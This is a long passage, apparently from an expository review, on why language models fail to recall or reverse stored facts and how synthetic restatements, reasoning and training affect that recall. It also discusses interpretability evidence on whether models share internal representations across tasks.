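Tests that use isolated facts may also make the problem look worse than it usually is. In another test, Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, and replaced the real words with invented ones. After fine-tuning, Gemini could reverse some of these relations better than chance, although it still did better when the facts were in its prompt. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that related statements help. A model that has read "birds include eagles" may also have read that eagles have wings, which makes it easier to conclude that eagles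 are birds. Much real knowledge comes with related statements like these, but a date or a person's name often does not.

The study covered only one family of models, and a smaller version of Gemini sometimes did worse when it was given facts in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. Much of the material also used nonsense words, which seem to make long prompts harder for models to use.

Later that year, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) proposed a general explanation in *Latent learning*. The term comes from experiments on rats in the 1920s. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze, but went straight to the right place when they later needed either. They had learned the locations at a time when they had no use for them. Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly fail to do this, and learn information in a way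 that suits their training task.

In their example, a model that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer whom Plato taught, with or without that sentence in the prompt. It can answer who taught Aristotle only when the sentence is in the prompt, and its success in that case shows that it can interpret the question.

In one test, small networks were trained from scratch on 20,000 statements about invented entities and the reversals of 19,800 of them. The networks had 19,800 examples from which to learn that the relations were reversible, but they still scored close to zero on the 200 reversals left out of training.

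In a second test, each network learned many codebooks, which are tables that replace one set of symbols with another. For some codebooks, it saw the complete table but never saw certain symbols in an encoded message. It could recite the table, and could use those symbols correctly when the table was in the prompt, but it almost always failed when it had to encode them from memory. This failure is closer to the original interaction problem than the failure to reverse a sentence, because the network learned the knowledge as a definition and could not use it for a different task.

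Putting the relevant training document back into the prompt, among irrelevant ones, largely solved both problems. This favours the relocation view, but the networks first needed practice at using information within a single document. Without that practice, they scored only about 12% on the reversals and 6% on the codes. The researchers also chose the relevant document themselves, whereas a working system has to find it.

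### Writing out the missing forms

A developer can add the missing forms to the training data instead of changing the prompt. In their study of Gemini, Lampinen and colleagues used a language model to write rephrasings, reversals and inferences from the original facts, and added these to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well on reversals as the model given the facts in its prompt, and better on some other tests.

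No engineer had to write these statements by hand, but somebody had to anticipate which kinds would be useful. The instructions included examples of reversal, such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In *Latent learning*, Lampinen and colleagues point out that this method requires guessing, at training time, which tasks will matter later. The relevance reason therefore applies here too, but to kinds of inference rather than individual facts.

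Training a model on paraphrases of a fact may not be enough for it to answer questions about the fact's consequences. In *New News*, Park, Zhang and Tanaka (2025) wrote 75 invented news items and 375 questions about what followed from them. In one item, mathematicians define the "addiplication" of x and y as (x + y) × y, and a question asks for the addiplication of 3 and 4, which is 28. Qwen2.5 models with at least three billion weights did well when the news was in the prompt but poorly after ordinary fine-tuning on it. Training on paraphrases helped little. When the models wrote their own questions and answers about each item and were trained on those, the larger ones did nearly as well in mathematics and programming as they had with the news in the prompt.

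Park and colleagues also found that the models learned almost nothing from this extra text when each training example began with the news item and continued with a question and answer. They think the news item makes the answer easy to predict, so the training error is already low and the weights hardly change. If that is right, a textbook that states a fact and then applies it teaches the application less well than two separate documents would. The removal argument relies on training text containing many uses of each fact, and this result suggests that some of those uses teach less than one might expect.

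Other researchers change the training procedure instead of writing new text. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains models on each text forwards and then backwards, keeping names intact. *KItCAT* (2026) corrupts some input words at random, which reduces the need for generated paraphrases.

In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined why one method of this type works. They trained Gemma-3 4B on passages with some words hidden, each followed by the complete passage. This raised its accuracy on reversed celebrity facts from about zero to 45%. When they repeated the training without ever hiding the name that the reversed question asks for, accuracy returned to zero. The method therefore worked by training the model on the reverse prediction.

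Their comparison of internal states also suggests that the model stored the two directions as separate entries, like Bylander and Chandrasekaran's rules for diagnosis and prediction. The analysis could detect only linear connections between the two, so it may have missed a more complicated link.

### Can a model use what it learned by rote?

Researchers disagree about whether a model must be trained on a fact in varied forms. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 invented facts for each of five relations, such as who is whose mother. Each fact consisted of one name, a meaningless symbol and the other name or term, and the model was trained on it 20 times, only in that form. It then correctly answered 36% of questions in ordinary language.

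Next, the researchers fine-tuned the model once on half of the facts, using a single ordinary wording for each relation. Accuracy on new wordings rose to 76%. For facts about who wrote a book, training on one fact in one wording was enough to reach about 75%. The more thoroughly the model had memorised the facts, the better it did. It could also answer in languages not used in the fine-tuning.

This seems to contradict the biographies, where more repetition did not help. One likely reason is what came before each fact. Wu and colleagues put the name right next to the fact, so the model had little else to link the fact to, while most details in a biography came after several others. Birth dates, which also stood next to the name, were the details that Allen-Zhu and Li's network recalled best. Qwen had also been pretrained on a vast amount of varied text, which may have helped as the celebrity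 biographies did. Neither explanation has been tested directly. Wu and colleagues also counted an answer as correct if the right name appeared anywhere in the first 50 tokens, which is more lenient than Allen-Zhu and Li's exact match.

Their result weakens the claim that every new fact needs several paraphrases. It is weaker evidence about reversal, because the questions in new wordings and languages still gave the first name and asked for the second.

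### Common facts and rare ones

For widely known facts, the training text supplies the varied forms without any work by an engineer. If each mention of a fact independently has a one-in-ten chance of using the less common order, the chance that none of n mentions uses it is 0.9ⁿ. That is 59% for five mentions and less than one in 30,000 for 100. One mention in the less common order may not be enough to learn from, but the expected number of such mentions grows in proportion to n.

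The best argument for the removal view in these experiments is that a model has probably been trained on a fact as common as the link between alcoholism and pneumococcal meningitis in both directions, even if it stored each direction separately.

But most facts are not mentioned so often. Golovneva and colleagues argue that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of words because so many facts are rare. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports that ordinary further training on a small collection of documents is ineffective, and that models learn more from a larger, varied collection generated from those documents.

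Developers have begun to apply this finding to working models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments as the reason for rewriting factual documents before training. More passes over the original documents had not solved the problem. Rewriting a broad collection of factual web pages raised the score on one test of factual questions by about three percentage points. To limit costs, the developers had first rewritten the sources they considered most useful, particularly Russian-language encyclopedias, so they still had to decide which knowledge was worth the effort, as engineers did in the 1980s.

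Restating facts can take little effort. *SPA* (2026) generates varied restatements with a short, fixed set of prompts, and matched or outperformed more complicated methods on three benchmarks. If the same prompts suit any document, adding a fact takes mostly computation. This resembles the plan of Iwasaki, Keller and Feigenbaum, who wanted programs to generate task-specific knowledge bases from a general one. It is still uncertain how many restatements a fact needs. Five were enough in the biographies, but *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) describes an experiment that used 200 to 300 short documents per invented entity in each language to imitate the variety of real text.

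Suppose a hospital changed a prescribing rule last month and recorded the change in a single memo. If it fine-tunes a model on the memo alone, the model may be able to repeat the rule but not apply it. The hospital could use a standard set of prompts to generate paraphrases, reversals and likely questions as further training data, and the model could then use the rule in the ways those prompts cover. For unanticipated uses, the experiments suggest that putting the memo in the model's prompt would work better.

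## Whether larger models and longer reasoning recover stored facts

The experiments with invented facts show that a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it. They don't show how often this happens with real knowledge in a large model, or whether a larger model or longer reasoning would fix it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) measured this for 13 models from Google and OpenAI. In the paper's metaphor, an empty shelf is a fact the model never stored, and a lost key is a fact it stored but cannot reach.

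### Encoded facts and known facts

The study used 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia pages, which developers probably include in their training text. One paragraph says that three former members of Friends Again formed the band Love and Money along with the bassist Bobby Paterson. Each fact came with ten questions, which for this one were:

- **Completion:** the model continues the paragraph, which stops after the word "bassist".
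- **Contextual question:** the model reads the same text, followed by a question asking for the bassist's name.
- **Direct questions:** two wordings of a question about who the bassist was, without the paragraph.
- **Reverse questions:** two wordings of a question about which band Paterson formed with the other three.
- **Multiple choice:** versions of the four direct and reverse questions, each with four options.

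Each model answered every question eight times with thinking and eight times without. The grade for a question q is

g(q) = correct answers / (correct answers + incorrect answers),

which leaves out answers too vague to judge. A model passes a question if g(q) is above 0.5.

A fact counts as encoded if the model passes either the completion or the contextual question without thinking. It counts as known if the model passes all four direct and reverse questions. This gives five profiles:

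- **Direct recall:** the fact is encoded, and known without thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** the fact is encoded, but known only with thinking.
- **Recall failure:** the fact is encoded, but not known even with thinking.
- **Encoding failure:** the fact is neither encoded nor known.
- **Inference without encoding:** the fact is not encoded, but known with thinking. The model may have worked it out from other facts, or the encoding tests may have missed it.

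The table shows the percentage of facts with each profile for seven of the models:

| Model | Direct recall | Recall with thinking | Recall failure | Encoding failure | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 65.7 | 10.3 | 19.6 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
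| Gemma 3 27B | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 | 23.1 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10.4 | 3.6 | 28.9 | 56.7 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 | 85.2 | 0.5 |

GPT-5 encoded 95% of the facts and Gemini 3 Pro 98%. Without thinking, however, GPT-5 could not recall about 34% of all the facts even though it had encoded them, and Gemini 3 Pro about 26%. Thinking recovered 40–65% of such facts among the models trained to think. Calderon and colleagues concluded that recall is now the main obstacle to accuracy in the best models.

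### Rare facts and reverse questions

Recall was worst where a question was least like the training text. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, taken from the least visited fifth of the pages, with popular facts, taken from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones, a gap of five points. Of the facts it had encoded, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones, a gap of 21 points. Reverse questions were harder than direct ones for every model but one. GPT-5 answered both wordings of the direct question correctly for 82.9% of its encoded facts, and both wordings of the reverse question for 74%.

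Thinking helped most with these difficult cases. It added 20 points to Gemini 3 Pro's recall of rare facts and 11 to its recall of popular ones. For GPT-5, it reduced the gap between direct and reverse questions from nine points to two.

In multiple choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine models they were easier. Calderon and colleagues take this to mean that the models have learned the association in both directions and have trouble only with recalling it. But a model that can only go from a band to its bassist could still pick the right answer, because "Love and Money" is among the options and the model could check each one in turn. Coda-Forno and colleagues found signs of two separate entries even in a model they had successfully trained to answer in both directions.

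Models do not always recognise an answer they cannot recall. In *Weakness Localization Is Not Enough* (2026), models that failed to recall a fact answered the corresponding recognition question correctly only 37.8% of the time.

### How the definitions widen the gap

Passing at least one of two tests is much easier than passing four out of four. Suppose a model passes each test for 90% of the facts, and its failures on different tests are independent. It will pass at least one of the two encoding tests for 1 − 0.1² = 99% of the facts, but all four recall tests for only 0.9⁴ = 66%. By these definitions, the model would be unable to recall a third of the facts it had encoded, even though it did equally well on every test. GPT-5's actual figures are similar, with 95% of facts encoded and 62% known without thinking.

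The definitions can exaggerate the effect of rarity in the same way. If a model passes each individual question for 96% of popular facts and 89% of rare ones, the gap on each question is seven points. The rule for encoding shrinks that gap to one point, while the rule for knowledge widens it to 22. This weakens the evidence from Gemini 3 Pro, whose small gap in encoding and large gap in recall suggest that rare facts are stored but hard to reach.

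Some of the study's breakdowns help separate real recall failures from this effect. Without thinking, GPT-5 knew 65% of its encoded facts, so it failed at least one of the four questions for the other 35%. It failed at least one direct wording for 17% and at least one reverse wording for 26%, so it failed in both directions for about 8%. For the other 92%, it passed both wordings in at least one direction.

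These figures also give a range for how often GPT-5 failed a single question. Averaged over the two wordings, it failed a direct question for between 9% and 17% of its encoded facts, and a reverse question for between 13% and 26%. The failure rate for an ordinary question is therefore probably less than half the 35% figure.

Two of the study's checks do not settle the matter. Calderon and colleagues raised the passing grade as high as 0.99 and reached the same conclusions, but a higher grade does not remove the contrast between "any" and "all". They also found no significant differences in 104 comparisons between pairs of wordings, but those comparisons used overall pass rates. Two wordings can have equal pass rates and still fail for different facts, as happened with average accuracy in the studies of prompt format.

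The encoding tests may also overcount stored facts, because they give the model about 100 words of context. The researchers removed facts that looked easy to guess, but the context could still help a model narrow down the answer. Testing a model on pages written after its training would show how often this happens.

### Larger and newer models

According to Calderon and colleagues, making a model larger increases what it stores but does not necessarily improve what it can access. They base this on the Gemma 3 family, where recall failures rose from 13% of all facts in the smallest model to 32% in the largest. But a model can only have a recall failure with a fact it has encoded, and the larger models had encoded far more. As a share of encoded facts, direct recall rose with every increase in size:

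| Gemma 3 model | Encoded facts, as % of all facts | Directly recalled, as % of encoded facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 14 | 6 |
| 4B | 43 | 24 |
| 12B | 64 | 37 |
| 27B | 76 | 47 |

Larger models in this family were better at both storing and recalling facts. Newer models did not always recall more of the facts they had encoded without thinking. GPT-4.1 recalled 69%, compared with 65% for GPT-5 and 61% for GPT-5.2. OpenAI has not disclosed the sizes of these models, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size and training.

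In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) measured recall failures by taking questions that a model had answered wrongly, supplying the first token of the correct answer, and letting the model continue. Across 16 models with public weights, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers longer than one token. Larger models made fewer errors, but the share corrected was 40–50% in 13 of the models, including those with 70 and 72 billion weights, and lower in the three least accurate.

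Supplying the first token of an answer also gives a hint, just as someone told that the host city of the 1900 Olympics begins with "P" may guess Paris without knowing the answer. Sok and colleagues therefore gave four models both the correct first token and the first token of another answer of the same type, such as another city, to which the model had assigned about the same probability. The models continued more confidently from the correct token 60–67% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This suggests that they had stored some information about the answer, but the preference is modest, and the hint probably accounts for many of the corrections.

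In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, with thinking enabled, on 1,094 questions about obscure facts. Each question had two documented answers because sources disagreed, such as 26 and 27 August 1910 for Mother Teresa's birth. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3 gave at least one documented answer and no wrong ones about 97–98% of the time. Size again made a large difference, with the failure rate in the Qwen3.5 family falling from 81% at two billion weights to 8.5% at 397 billion.

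The three strongest models gave both answers only about half the time. Pan and colleagues treat this as incomplete recall, but a model may also omit a date because it classifies the source as mistaken. It is also easier to give an acceptable answer when there are two, so these results are not directly comparable with those for GPT-5.

No profile of this kind appears to exist yet for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4.

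### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Recalling who played bass in a band doesn't take several steps of logic, so it is not obvious why thinking should help. In models trained to think, thinking increased the number of questions they got right almost every time. Calderon and colleagues therefore rule out, as the main explanation for these models, that thinking only makes answers more varied and so gives the model more chances to be right. With the Gemma models, which were only prompted to reason step by step, correct answers appeared more often among the eight attempts but became less consistent.

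They conclude that thinking mainly helps models reach facts they have already stored. Their evidence is that thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that a model did not directly know, but less than 20% of the facts it had not encoded. This comparison is uneven because models had missed only one or two of the four questions about many of the encoded facts, and so needed less improvement to pass. Some of these facts might have passed on a second attempt even without thinking.

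To test the possible mechanisms more directly, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the words "Let me think.", repeated to match the original length. Accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2%. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the model was apparently using the extra tokens for computation even though the text was meaningless. Lengthening the filler helped only up to about 2,000 tokens, and filler never matched real reasoning when the model had many attempts at each question.

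The content of the reasoning also mattered. When asked for the tenth king of Nepal with thinking turned off, the model gave a wrong name, but with thinking on it listed the kings in order and found the right one. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from this reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest in the prompt with thinking turned off. The model again answered correctly, but when given filler of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

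Lists like this fit context-bound recall, since a text about the tenth king may well mention the others. This is close to the relocation view, except that the model, rather than a person preparing a prompt, writes the context that makes the fact accessible. The effect of the filler is closer to Bylander and Chandrasekaran's encoding reason, because the stored fact seems to be in a form that takes more computation to use than a direct answer allows.

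False facts in a model's own reasoning can also lead it to a wrong answer. Gemini's final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all the facts in its reasoning were correct, compared with 26.4% when at least one was wrong. This is partly because hard questions produce more errors in both the reasoning and the final answer, but a smaller gap remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

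### Training a model to recall

Reasoning models learn to think mostly from mathematics and programming, which may not teach them the best way to recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, added "think step-by-step" to the prompts of four such models. Scores on factual questions rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points, and GPT-5.2's score on one set of questions rose from 57.0% to 58.1%. The gain is evidence that the models could recall more than they did by default, but it is too small to support the relocation view much.

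Training had a larger effect. Ma and Hewitt trained the open model GPT-OSS-20B by rewarding it for correct answers to trivia questions. Its score rose from 60.1% to 70.0% on other questions from the same set, and from 30.7% to 34.9% on Natural Questions, a set based on Google searches.

Similar training can improve recall even when models answer without reasoning first. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) rewarded models only for correct direct answers, and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in the training questions. Qwen2.5-72B's score on Natural Questions rose from 34.6% to 49.6%. The training seems to have made existing answers more likely instead of teaching new facts, because the untrained models could usually produce the newly correct answers when given 256 attempts per question, though some of these would be lucky guesses. On SimpleQA, a much harder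 test where the models initially scored 3–6%, training did not meaningfully improve scores.

These results favour the view that pretrained models remove the interaction problem, because practice on some facts improved the recall of others. Developers would not have to prepare each fact separately, and a model might eventually need reasoning less often.

The same approach has been less successful with facts that a model learned in only one direction. In *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026) fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash on two sets of invented facts, then trained it to think about questions on the first set. This training also helped with questions on the second set, whereas adding reversals and inferences from the first set to the training text did not. Training the model to think therefore has an advantage over writing out missing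 forms, which someone has to repeat for each new body of knowledge.

But thinking did not let the model reverse a fact directly. Asked which celebrity was a free-diver who swam with the Kraken, it went through the invented celebrities one at a time, recalled what each was known for, and rejected those that did not match. Each check went from name to description, the direction in which the model had learned the facts. The model did better than without thinking, but still much worse than when the facts were in its prompt, because it sometimes failed to generate the right name or recall a description correctly.

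### A general remedy or a particular strategy

Someone who believes pretraining removes the interaction problem can point out that a model's thinking requires no knowledge engineer. A hospital can turn on thinking for every question and pay for the extra computation, without writing separate rules for diagnosis and teaching or knowing which facts its model has trouble recalling. Bredeweg described this trade of computation for generality in 1992, and computation has become much cheaper since then, while experts' time has not.

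Supporters of the inheritance view can reply that the interaction problem, by definition, includes dependence on the inference strategy. If GPT-5 can produce a fact only after thinking, the fact is stored in a form that suits one inference strategy and not another. By the study's strict standard, this was true of more than a fifth of the facts. The dependence is the same as it would be if an engineer had chosen that form.

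The dependence matters when a model writes a long report, because it may use several facts in each sentence without stopping to think about each one. Thinking only when necessary would save computation, but the model would have to recognise which facts it cannot recall directly, which Calderon and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem.

Both sides can be right about different parts of the original problem. An expert system's knowledge depended on its inference strategy, which made extra work for engineers because the strategy changed with the task. If thinking works for every task, a model's knowledge still depends on a strategy, but the strategy stays the same, so most of that extra work would disappear.

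Reversal is the clearest case in which this may not hold. If a model has learned only that alcoholism raises the risk of pneumococcal meningitis, and a user asks who is at risk of the disease, the model can list a dozen common risk factors and check each one. If the user asks which of several thousand drugs was the subject of a warning in a single memo, this method could take thousands of checks, and the model might never list the right drug. Researchers could test this by training a model on one-way facts about increasingly large sets of names. If reverse questions needed more reasoning as the set grew, the model would still be searching through knowledge stored in a form that did not suit the question.

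## Whether models use the same internal representation across tasks

A model that can suggest a diagnosis, explain it to a student and fill in a table may use one stored fact about alcoholism and meningitis for all three tasks, or a separate copy for each. Its answers could be the same either way, so researchers have to examine the internal states that pass from one layer of the network to the next. A task-general representation is an internal state that stands for the same content whatever task the model is doing. The removal argument is much stronger if training produces such representations, because a fact represented separately for each task may not be available for a new task.

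### Features shared between languages and tasks

The individual units of a network are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) get around this by training a replacement model, which imitates part of the network using units called features. Few features are active at once, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers trace how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next token.

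Such a trace describes the replacement model, which may work differently from the original. The researchers therefore check it by suppressing or activating a feature's pattern in the original network and seeing whether the output changes as the trace predicts.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the trace, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

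Haiku therefore used the intermediate fact to compute its answer, and it could combine a different state with the same request for a capital. But both prompts involved the same task, so this is weak evidence that models share representations across tasks. Haiku also used shortcuts that skipped the intermediate step.

In a test that varied the form of the request more, the researchers asked Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features they had grouped as multilingual, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in all three simplified traces. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, Haiku gave a synonym in the language of the request. This required activating the new features at about six times their natural strength.

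The researchers also compared longer texts with their translations, using the measure

overlap = features active in both versions / features active in either version.

The overlap was greatest in the middle layers and was greater in Haiku than in a smaller model. The first and last layers were much more specific to each language.

The best evidence of sharing between tasks comes from addition. One feature responds when Haiku adds a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. The same feature was active when Haiku predicted the end time of an observation in a table of astronomical measurements, and when it predicted the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Each volume's year is its number plus 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for adding two numbers ending in 9, Haiku's prediction changed from 1995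 to 1998. This experiment is close to the test of shared arithmetic that Bommasani and colleagues had suggested.

When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Haiku described the school method of carrying the one, which it apparently had not used. In the trace, one path estimated the size of the answer while another found its last digit. Lindsey and colleagues point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learns to add by a different process. MYCIN, by contrast, could apply rules that it could not explain.

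### How much of the computation is visible

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

Ameisen and colleagues tested replacements for a smaller, 18-layer model, and the largest chose the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. They excluded prompts on which the original model was wrong or more than 80% confident, so agreement on ordinary text is probably higher. To study a single prompt, they add corrections that make the replacement's output match the original's exactly, but nobody can interpret the corrections. They then cut the trace to about a tenth of its parts, which loses about 20% of the behaviour it explains.

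The traces also do not show why a network moves information from one word to another, a process called attention. In the prompts about opposites, which are used as evidence of sharing, the important step from "small" to "large" seems to depend on attention, so the traces do not show how that step works.

These limits could bias the results in either direction. Features that several tasks share may be easier to recognise, which would make sharing look more common than it is. But the method sometimes splits one concept into several features, so two tasks may share a mechanism without sharing any feature the researchers can identify. Lindsey and colleagues regard the generalisation they detect as a lower bound.

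### Why shared content may not be enough

Suppose a network turns a prompt x into an internal state h(x), and its later layers turn that state into an answer for task t:

answer = rₜ(h(x)).

Here rₜ stands for the read-out, the part of the computation that uses the state for task t. If two tasks produce the same state for the same fact, the content is shared. The model still gives a wrong answer if the read-out for one of the tasks is poor, which may happen if that task was rare in training. Shared content is therefore necessary but not sufficient for reusing a single stored fact.

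When answering in English, French and Chinese, Haiku used mostly the same features for largeness, but separate features for each language to turn them into a word. The shared features also had stronger direct links to English words than to French or Chinese ones. A model like this could have the right concept active and still express it less reliably in some languages.

A model sometimes works out a fact too late to use it. Lindsey and colleagues cite research on two-step questions in which a model worked out the intermediate fact only in a late layer. The remaining layers lacked the knowledge needed for the second step, even though earlier layers had it. This resembles the encoding reason, since a fact has to be in a place where the reasoning procedure can use it. If the model writes the intermediate fact down, it can use that fact from the first layer onward, which may be part of why thinking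 helps.

The probes that Pecher and colleagues trained, which did better on a model's middle layers than near its output, pointed the same way.

### Do separately trained models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes are converging on the same representation of the world. Huh and colleagues reason that fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so models should become more alike as developers train them on more tasks. They exempt special-purpose systems, which may do better with shortcuts. Their reasoning is one argument for expecting a model to share content across tasks, because a representation that has to serve many tasks would be unlikely to suit only one.

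To test convergence, they used pictures from Wikipedia with their captions. A vision model represented the pictures and a language model represented the captions. For each item they found the k nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the items with the most similar representations, and calculated

alignment = average of (neighbours in common / k).

Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more with the vision models, but alignment reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. With ten neighbours and 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01. A score of 0.16 is far above chance, but the models shared fewer than two of ten neighbours on average. Huh and his colleagues left open whether this counts as strong agreement.

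Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some of the apparent convergence came from the measurements. Many similarity measures give higher scores to networks with more units per layer, even when the networks have nothing in common. Deeper networks also offer more pairs of layers to compare, and researchers usually report the best pair. Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions to see what scores chance would produce, then rescaled each real score s:

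calibrated score = max(0, (s − c) / (1 − c)).

Scores exceed the threshold c by chance only about 5% of the time. After this correction, measures that compare the overall geometry of two models no longer rose clearly with the language model's ability. For one widely used measure, the correlation with ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while for the measure of shared neighbours it stayed near 0.85. The models increasingly agreed on which items were close together, but not on the distances between them.

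Agreement between models seems to extend beyond close neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) links all the items in each model into a single tree with the smallest total length, then compares which pairs of items are linked in two models' trees. Agreement on the links remained after calibration and generally increased with model capacity. When the lengths of the links also had to match, agreement was weaker and the increase with capacity flattened out.

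This evidence bears only indirectly on the interaction problem, because the experiments compare different models representing the same items, not one model doing different tasks. Two models could represent exactly the same diseases as similar even if each stored separate associations for diagnosis and prediction. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers also disagree about what the models are converging to.

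### Signals of truth under changes of wording

Researchers also use probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal states, to look for a signal of truth. They record the network's state at the end of many true and false statements, train a probe on some of these states and test it on the rest. If the probe succeeds, the states contain information that separates true statements from false ones, but the network may not use it.

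*LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used probes to test whether that signal remains when a statement's form changes. The study covered ten models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The researchers added typos or stray punctuation to statements, reordered the words to imitate Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They measured how unfamiliar the results were using perplexity, exp(L), where L is the model's average prediction error.

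Haller and colleagues scored each probe by the chance that it would rank a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. For Llama-3.1-8B on simple statements, the score was at least 0.96 with the original wording, and it fell as perplexity rose. They trained a new probe for each altered set of statements, so the decline was not just due to an old probe failing on new text. The signal also weakened about as quickly on exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form.

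The inheritance view predicts this pattern, but typos can also make a statement harder to understand. If a model can't identify the city from a misspelt name, it can't judge the statement, even if it has stored the fact. The effect of translation is harder to explain this way because translation lowered the scores without noticeably raising perplexity, though some of that loss may come from machine translation errors.

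The result for translations is compatible with the shared features in Haiku, because those features mostly represent what a text is about, and a model could share them between languages without having an equally clear signal of truth in each. The models also differ. It is unclear whether larger models are more robust. Llama's 70-billion-weight version declined most steeply in tests with a trained probe, but asking the models directly whether statements were true suggested a slight benefit from size.

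Training a new probe for each kind of input can show that a model represents the information, but not that it represents it the same way each time. To test that, researchers have to apply an existing probe to new inputs without retraining it. Haller and colleagues cite several studies in which truth probes trained on one dataset or task failed on others, and some in which they transferred between tasks that needed similar skills. Both kinds of test have been run on negation. Earlier researchers had found that a probe trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. A new probe trained on negated statements, however, did as well on them as probes did on the original statements. The model apparently still represented the information when statements were negated, but in a form that the old probe could not detect.

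### Orbits without Newton's laws

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave a trained model a few examples of a new task and studied how it extended them to other cases. This avoids the question of whether a network uses what a probe finds. A model that represents planets by their positions, velocities and masses should be able to learn any simple function of those quantities from little data.

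They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions of orbits were almost perfect. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The predictions were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best described them, they got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One formula depended only on a cosine of a cosine of a mass. A simple method that received the true positions, velocities and masses recovered Newton's law every time, so the task was possible for a system with the right representation.

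A planet's mass hardly affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network may have had no reason to learn it. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. Only the distance changes within an orbit, but the network still did not produce the correct law.

Their experiments with the board game Othello show more clearly what such training can leave out. Networks trained on lists of moves produced legal moves over 99% of the time. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board, it often got the colour of some pieces wrong, but its incorrect boards frequently allowed the same legal moves as the real ones. The network had kept the distinctions needed to predict the next move. The relevance reason therefore applies here too, although no engineer decided what to leave out.

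The same experiments also contain evidence of reuse. When the researchers trained networks to identify which colour had more pieces on the board, a network that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that had not. Learning to predict moves had produced something useful for the second task, even if it was not a complete representation of the board.

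*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces the failure with orbits to the network's design. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and gave each interval its own symbol, so the network had to learn from scratch which intervals were next to each other. Liu and colleagues gave their networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

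The result then depended on how many earlier positions a network could use. With a long history, it fitted an ellipse to the whole path, as Kepler had done. When it could use only the most recent positions, its internal states came to represent forces, as in Newton's theory. The representation changed with the method of calculation available to the network, even though the prediction task was the same. This illustrates the encoding reason in a system that nobody encoded by hand. It also means the original failure is not a general limit on what networks can learn by prediction.

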